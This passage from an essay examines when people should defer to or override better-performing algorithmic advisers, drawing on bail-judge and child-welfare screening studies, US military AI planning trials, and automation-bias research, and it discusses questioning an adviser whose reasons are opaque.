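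These overrides are hard to judge because some of the outcomes are never observed. If a judge releases a defendant whom the algorithm rated as dangerous, we can see later whether the defendant misbehaved, but if the judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns what that person would have done. A judge who detained too many people could therefore look very accurate, since few of those he released would cause trouble. Angelova and colleagues developed statistical methods that account for the missing outcomes.

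They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides no better than random. Overrides by the other 10% beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These percentages count judges rather than decisions, so they don't mean that nine overrides in ten were wrong, because a judge whose overrides are no better than random will still be right some of the time.

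A complete ban on overrides looks wasteful because a minority of judges override the score successfully, but unlimited discretion looks worse because most do not. A court would do best to let only the good judges overrule the score, but it would need a long record to identify them. Suppose 90 of 100 judges make the better choice in half of their overrides, and the other ten do so in 60%. The court gives discretion to every judge who was right in at least 60% of past overrides. With 25 overrides per judge, about 19 of the ordinary judges would pass by luck, along with six of the good ones. With 100 overrides each, only two or three ordinary judges would pass, along with five of the good ones. Even then, the court would have to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released.

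Judges may also follow a recommendation without believing it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared judges' decisions with and without an explicit recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes how risky a decision is for the judge, who can point to the algorithm's advice if a released defendant then commits a crime.

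Elections have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before a contested election, and returned to normal soon afterwards. The rate of misconduct hardly changed. The judges can't have learned something about the algorithm's accuracy just before the election and forgotten it a few weeks later, so they were probably protecting themselves from blame. How often staff follow good advice is therefore an unreliable measure of whether they trust it.

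### Call screeners who resisted faulty scores

The clearest case of useful overrides comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers take reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) describes a tool that scores these reports by estimating, for each child involved, the risk of another report and the risk that the authorities will later place the child outside the home. The worker sees the highest score. During the study period, 92.5% of reports had a score.

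If a child's placement score was 18 or more, the tool marked the report for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it. Workers could override a low score and investigate without such approval. This difference is reasonable if missing a child in danger is much worse than investigating a family unnecessarily.

A fault in the tool then created an unplanned test. The tool miscalculated some of the information about families' earlier contact with child welfare services, so some reports received the wrong score. If workers had followed the score alone, their decisions would have been wrong in the same direction. Following an automated system even when other information contradicts it is called automation bias.

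The workers did not always follow the score. They could look up the correct history in the county's records, which helped them make better decisions when the score was wrong, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. They also drew on their experience and on what callers told them, and sent some reports for investigation despite low scores.

The screeners could notice that the tool had got facts wrong without being better than it at predicting harm, because they had access to the correct facts independently of the tool. A screener who saw only the score, or a summary produced by the same faulty software, could not have noticed the problem.

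Edwards's best decisions in correspondence chess, like those of the call screeners, relied on information he could check, in his case a fact about the endgame that the engine had not taken into account. The hiring managers had extra information too, but an impression from an interview is much harder to check than a case file or a blocked endgame. They also had less chance to learn from their mistakes, because managers never see how long the applicants they turned down would have stayed. Private information alone is therefore a poor reason to let someone override a better adviser, but it is a much stronger reason when that person can say what the adviser has missed and someone else can confirm it.

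## Military decisions: what carries over from Go and what does not

A political leader or military commander could face the Go player's problem with lives at stake. Suppose a planning system with a better record than the commander's staff recommends a plan the staff would never have chosen, and nobody can say why the plan is good. The staff might be wrong to doubt it, as people were about Move 37, or right, as Redmond was when he criticized AlphaGo in game 5.

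None of the trials described below shows that a planning system has such a record, but armed forces already use AI in operations. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used the language model Claude in Operation Epic Fury, through a Palantir platform.

### Five conditions that Go meets

Engineers could build superhuman Go programs, and players could confirm that the programs were superhuman, because Go has fixed rules, an agreed aim, quick and clear results, games that are easy to replay, and a long record of similar games. War lacks each of these to some degree.

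KataGo could learn by playing itself because its practice games were real games of Go. War has few fixed rules. An enemy can introduce a new weapon, an ally can close its airspace, and neither side sees the whole board. A planning system therefore has to practise in a simulation, where it learns how to win the simulation. If the simulated trucks never break down, it may find a plan that works only with such trucks, and the staff could mistake this plan for a real discovery. They can test the plan by changing the simulation's assumptions, though only the ones they think of. If the plan wins 90% of simulated battles but only 50% when supplies arrive two days late, they have found an assumption to investigate, even though they still can't explain the plan.

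Go players also agree on what winning means. A military leader cares about casualties, allies and what follows the war, and may not have decided how to weigh these against each other. He can set limits before the system starts planning, such as a ban on attacks near hospitals. But limits don't give the system a way to choose among the plans they allow, and the leader may leave out a limit that seemed too obvious to mention.

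A Go game ends within hours with a score that a beginner can count, whereas a war may last for years and historians may still dispute who won. A leader also never learns how the plans he rejected would have turned out. He can get earlier feedback if the system advising him logs predictions that can soon be checked, such as an 80% chance that a bridge will be open by Thursday, and his staff log their own. If the system always said 80%, the staff always said 70%, and the true chance was 80%, the results of about 180 predictions would typically favour the system by 100 to 1. A headquarters could collect that many in a few months. However, predictions from one campaign can all fail together if the system has misjudged the enemy's intentions, and a system that predicts short-term events well may still give bad advice on how to end a war.

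Wargames offer a quicker verdict on a whole plan, but a referee has to decide what each move achieves. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, cites Stephen Downes-Martin, a specialist on wargames, who calls the referee the dominant player because he controls the reality that everyone else sees. Epstein measured how much this matters in an exercise about a security incident, with scripted players and AI referees. For each of 378 actions, the referee set a target that the roll of a 20-sided die had to reach. Epstein then kept the rolls fixed and had the same AI judge the actions again. Between 14 and 16% of outcomes changed when the referee could rule freely, and 3 to 6% when it started from a number in a rulebook.

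These rates compound over a game. If a plan depends on ten rulings and each has a 15% chance of changing, at least one will change in about 80% of repeats, assuming the changes are independent. At 5%, the figure is still about 40%. Total scores can obscure these changes. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only eight. Epstein's preprint has not been peer reviewed, he is affiliated with the organisation that built the exercise, and he did not study a battle. He also stresses that rulings can be consistent and still wrong. A strict rulebook can also put a surprising plan at a disadvantage, because its writers may not have foreseen what makes the plan work.

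A Go player can easily replay a position, trying a suggested move many times and comparing it with his own. A war happens only once, and a plan with a 70% chance of success can still fail, so failure alone can't show whether the plan was bad or unlucky. Military staffs do replay plans on a small scale. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes how they work through an action, the enemy's reaction and their own counteraction to expose weaknesses. But if one plan succeeded in 60% of exercises and another in 50%, a staff would need about 200 exercises of each for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. AI could make such repetition easier, and *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that a senior Air Force official expects AI to transform wargames. More repetitions would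 reduce the effect of luck but wouldn't correct errors in the game's assumptions.

A leader can instead carry out a plan in stages and decide after each one whether to continue. Suppose 20% of the system's surprising plans are bad, and the first stage succeeds in 90% of good plans and 50% of bad ones. A success would lower the chance that the plan is bad from 20% to 12%, while a failure would raise it to 56%. A failure is therefore stronger evidence against the plan than a success is for it. Some plans can't be divided this way. For example, a small landing on one beach would warn the enemy to defend the others.

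Researchers could compare nearly six million professional Go moves, but major wars are rare and differ from one another. Exercises can supply more cases than wars, but far fewer than Go. A system that succeeded in all of its first 20 exercises could still have a failure rate of about one in seven, the 95% upper confidence bound. Historical campaigns make a poor test for language models because their training data probably includes the outcomes.

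A second system could check the first, but if both learned from the same histories and doctrine, the military's accepted principles for fighting, they may share mistakes. It would help more by looking for the enemy's best reply. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) describes a program that does this in 50 invented scenarios, including air defence and a humanitarian evacuation. In one version, the program draws eight possible enemy responses to a fixed plan and keeps the one with the highest quality score. In another, it also gives credit for following doctrine. A separate simulated battle adjusts each side's combat power partly by how well its plan follows doctrine. The paper acknowledges that these checks are limited. They would penalise an unorthodox plan even if it worked, and a search that favours doctrine could miss an unorthodox reply that would defeat the plan being tested.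 A real enemy would look for such gaps, as the attacking program did against KataGo.

War resembles Go more at some levels than at others. Matching aircraft with targets involves known ranges, fuel loads and weapon types, and an officer can check many of the results. Judging whether a campaign will make an enemy negotiate meets almost none of the five conditions. Most published trials concern tasks like matching aircraft with targets.

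### Trials of AI-generated plans

Military staffs call a proposed plan a course of action. In 2025 the US Air Force tested tools for generating courses of action in a series of short experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The Air Force claimed that in the first experiment AI made planning seven times faster without making more mistakes than humans.

In the second, the task was to choose aircraft and weapons for a set of targets. Human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, rates the software as accurate as humans. But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters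 that not all of the machine plans would work, and described subtle errors such as not choosing the right sensor for the weather. Both accounts can be true if the human plans also contained errors.

The number of plans also makes them hard to check. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Henley also mentions a case in which 70% of recommendations were valid and one change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, 1,800 of 6,000 plans would be invalid. An officer who spent ten seconds on each plan would need almost 17 hours to look at all 6,000, and ten seconds is too short to notice an unsuitable sensor.

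Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the third experiment, in September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, 48% of which were "viable and tactically valid". AI systems took less than a minute, and the best tool reached 97%.

That comparison favours the machines in several ways. It sets the best tool against people in general, and neither the official account nor the press coverage gives scores for the other tools. If seven tools, one for each team that took part, were no better than the crews and each submitted 20 plans, the best would still score about 63% on average through luck. Luck alone therefore can't explain the winner's 97%, but the typical tool may have done much worse.

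Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers also deliberately put the crews under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training, with about 20 pages of unfamiliar briefing material. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool, however, had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written material so that its software could use them. Weather had caused trouble for the tools in the previous experiment, but this simulation could not fully include its effects, so human operators added them by hand.

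The Air Force judged the plans, but neither account says who the judges were or whether they knew which plans came from machines. They judged whether each plan was valid, with enough fuel and suitable weapons, but a valid plan may still be worse than another valid plan. They accepted 97% of the best tool's plans, so few of those plans can have looked wrong, and the result provides almost no evidence about surprising recommendations. If the judges rejected a brilliant plan because they misunderstood it, or accepted a plausible one with a hidden flaw, the score would not reveal the mistake.

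Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in producing an executable plan. If tools did each step correctly 97% of the time and their errors were independent, about two-thirds of plans would contain no errors.

The Air Force combined several tools in a two-week trial called MASH in May 2026. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes a remarkable rise in the volume and quality of plans during the second week but gives no figures for quality. The operators who evaluated the tools worked directly with the developers, who changed the software in response to their comments. This helps improve a product but makes an impartial verdict on it less likely. One captain said his team had needed 50 minutes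 to an hour for one task and could now finish five or six in about the same time. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

The Army's reports are more mixed. It tested a planning program called COA-GPT at a large exercise in July 2026. The official account, DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, says the program could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but doesn't report whether its plans were better. An Army unit that trained in Louisiana in April 2026 used AI for other work but not to develop courses of action. Its representative, Bell, told Breaking Defense (2026) that language models don't really understand three-dimensional space. An article in Military Strategy Magazine reports that experiments at the US Army War College found a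 similar weakness, as well as unreliable calculation and memory. These findings may not apply to newer models or to programs designed to calculate routes, as some of the Air Force's tools were.

Planners may get more from language models by using them to widen the search for options than by asking them for a final choice. According to an article in War on the Rocks on planning teams, the models' value is most obvious in divergent thinking, when the team wants many different options. A staff can benefit from an option it would have missed, as long as it can recognise that the option is good.

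All this evidence comes from armed forces or from reporters who interviewed their officers. The reporters added important caveats but did not test the tools. Only an independent trial could show how often officers reject plans that would have worked. It would have to hide each plan's source from the judges and test both the plans they rejected and those they accepted against a live opponent.

### How people responded to advice in seconds

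*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) provides independent evidence about how people respond to advice. The study surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft with hidden or partly hidden features belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

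Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. Those with a moderate background did so 25% of the time, and those with the most did so 16% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with no background distrust AI, people with a little trust it too much, and people with a lot rely on it more appropriately. Few participants had a background near the top of the scale, so the 16% figure is less certain than the others.

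The experiment tests reliance on a poor adviser, whose advice was by design wrong about as often as right. The low figure at the top of the scale therefore reflects good sense, but the same reluctance toward a superhuman adviser would lead to worse decisions. The participants also had little skill, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5.

Two other results are more relevant to a leader. Describing an adviser as extensively tested, rather than still in testing, raised the rate at which participants switched their answers by less than two percentage points. If leaders react as weakly to evidence about a system's record, even a convincing test may change few decisions. Some participants were better at judging when to switch. Among those who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected an error rose from about 50% to nearly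 70% as their background in AI increased.

The participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study were members of the public identifying aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn reasonably argue that relatively junior personnel would do this work and might behave much like the public. That argument doesn't extend to commanders choosing a plan, because they have years of training and hours to consult others.

### Deferring, overriding and learning in command

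One argument for deferring to the system is that the leader has to act on some plan. If he rejects the system's plan, he follows the staff's, and deaths from that plan's failures count just as much. If the system's plans fail in 10 of 100 comparable cases and the staff's in 25, deference prevents 15 failures. The staff will usually object to risks already included in the system's calculations, and a leader who accepts only what they can explain will never benefit when the system's plan is better for reasons they can't identify. He may also have too little time to investigate. This argument is persuasive for decisions that recur often, produce clear results and allow recovery from a mistake, such as routing supply aircraft. It weakens as cases become less comparable, because there is then little evidence for the failure rates.

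Those who favour overriding can cite cases in which organisations deferred too readily. In 2003, errors in the Patriot air-defence missile's automated identification system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to human and machine failures and to an organisation that favoured the automated settings by default. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn that reliance on automation can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors. A leader may also have information that the system lacks, such as an ally's private warning that it will close its ports. If he can, he should give the system that information and ask again. He has good reason to override the system if its plan still uses the ports, or if the plan risks an irreversible disaster.

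A leader could also override the advice for worse reasons, such as to show that he is in charge or to avoid blame if a strange decision fails. Fear of blame can also push him to follow the advice, as it seems to have done with judges before elections. An order to record every override, with a reason that someone else can check, would make these motives easier to notice, though it would not remove them.

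Commanders who learned from a system would less often have to choose between deferring to it and overriding it. Go professionals had months or years to study privately with engines before tournaments, while a crisis may allow a leader only hours. Commanders could do much of their learning in peacetime, by studying the system's plans, trying them in exercises and finding out where it tends to fail. If the staff recorded each objection before an exercise and how the plan performed afterwards, they could estimate how often they reject bad plans and how often they reject good ones. A leader needs both figures, among others, to decide how much weight to give the staff's doubts.

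The Go evidence also limits this reply. Professionals improved most in openings, where similar positions recur, and a crisis may be more like the later stages of a game. Officers could probably learn to move supplies or protect airfields better by studying a system's plans, because such problems recur, but they are much less certain to learn to judge a wholly new war. They would also have to keep learning as the system changed and as they moved to other posts.

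People can come to trust a tool by using it without learning how accurate it is. A lieutenant in the third Air Force experiment said that using the tools had increased her trust, although she described some of their plans as only "about 80% solutions". She may have been right to trust them more, but the experiment can't show this because it didn't compare trust with accuracy.

Heavy use of AI could even leave fewer officers doing the work that would have taught them. An article in Small Wars Journal describes a training exercise in which one officer with no expertise in artillery or intelligence used a model to write guidance on both. Summaries that had rarely exceeded three pages now averaged 20. The article presents this as a success, and the documents may well have been good. But the officer could not have checked them as a specialist would, and the commander had far more to read. Small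 Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that set two students with AI agents against a staff of 14 in the first detailed study of a mission. If armies adopt the smaller team, 12 fewer officers will get that practice. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* predicts that AI will let people leave more technical and tactical detail to the system and spend more time on strategy, but officers learn to judge a strategy partly by working through such detail.

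### Questioning an adviser whose reasons are out of reach

Long before AI, political leaders took advice from people who knew more about war than they did. In *Supreme Command* (2002), the political scientist Eliot Cohen described how successful wartime politicians dealt with their generals through an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly but the politician keeps probing and has the final say. A politician who knows less than his generals can still notice when an answer is evasive, contradicts an earlier one or fails to satisfy other officers.

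Such questioning works only if somebody in the room can assess the answers. A language model can answer every question fluently without revealing why the system prefers its plan. In the chess experiments, even titled players struggled to tell better reasons from worse ones. A leader who judged a planning system by how good its answers sounded might be rewarding only eloquence.

He can still ask the system questions whose answers other people can test, even if he doesn't understand how it found the plan. He might ask what the plan assumes about the enemy's fuel, and have intelligence officers investigate. He might ask what would go wrong with the plan his staff prefer, and have officers play out the system's answer and try to refute it. He might also ask what events in the first three days would show that the plan is failing, so that he can watch for them and stop if they occur.

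*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes an interface that would help with this by showing commanders how the system predicted each outcome and in which phase of an operation an advantage appears. The paper describes such openness as essential for judging whether a plan is optimal. That goal is too ambitious, since nobody can know that a plan is the best without also judging the alternatives. But if the interface showed that most of a plan's advantage came from an enemy fuel shortage in the third phase, the staff would know to check whether that shortage was likely.

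The staff can also give the system the same problem several times with changes that should not matter, such as new names for the units. If its recommendation changes, they have found a fault without judging the plan. But a system with a blind spot may give the same bad advice every time. This kind of questioning works best when the plan depends on a few large assumptions. If the plan's merit comes from many small advantages, there may be no single claim to check, just as nobody could point to one short sequence that justified Move 37.

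### Disputes about means and disputes about aims

A leader may reject a plan because he thinks it will fail, or because he doesn't want what it would achieve. The system's record is relevant only to the first objection.

Suppose one plan has a 90% chance of capturing a port and would lead to 3,000 deaths, while another has a 75% chance and would lead to 500. Choosing the first plan makes sense only if a 15-point higher chance of success justifies 2,500 more deaths, which means capturing the port must be worth at least about 16,700 lives (2,500 divided by 0.15). If the system has forecast well before, the leader has reason to accept its estimates of success and casualties even when his staff disagree. But accurate forecasts, however many, can't show that the port is worth that many lives. A recommendation of the first plan depends on some such valuation, which perhaps nobody chose deliberately.

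This problem is easy to miss in Go because the rules set the aim. If a leader values a territory but the system was told only to end the war quickly, he could mistake a plan that abandons the territory for an error, as some spectators did with AlphaGo's safe moves. The staff might then spend hours looking for a military error in a plan that suits the aim the system was given but not the leader's. Asking the system for the best plan under several aims would help reveal this mismatch. If its recommendation stays the same, the dispute is probably about means.

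Many apparent aims are also means to something else. The leader may want the port only because he expects its loss to make the enemy negotiate. That expectation is a forecast, so it could be wrong, and a system with a good record of such forecasts could correct it. But greater skill at winning wars gives an adviser no special authority on whether he should accept a settlement that leaves the enemy's government in power.
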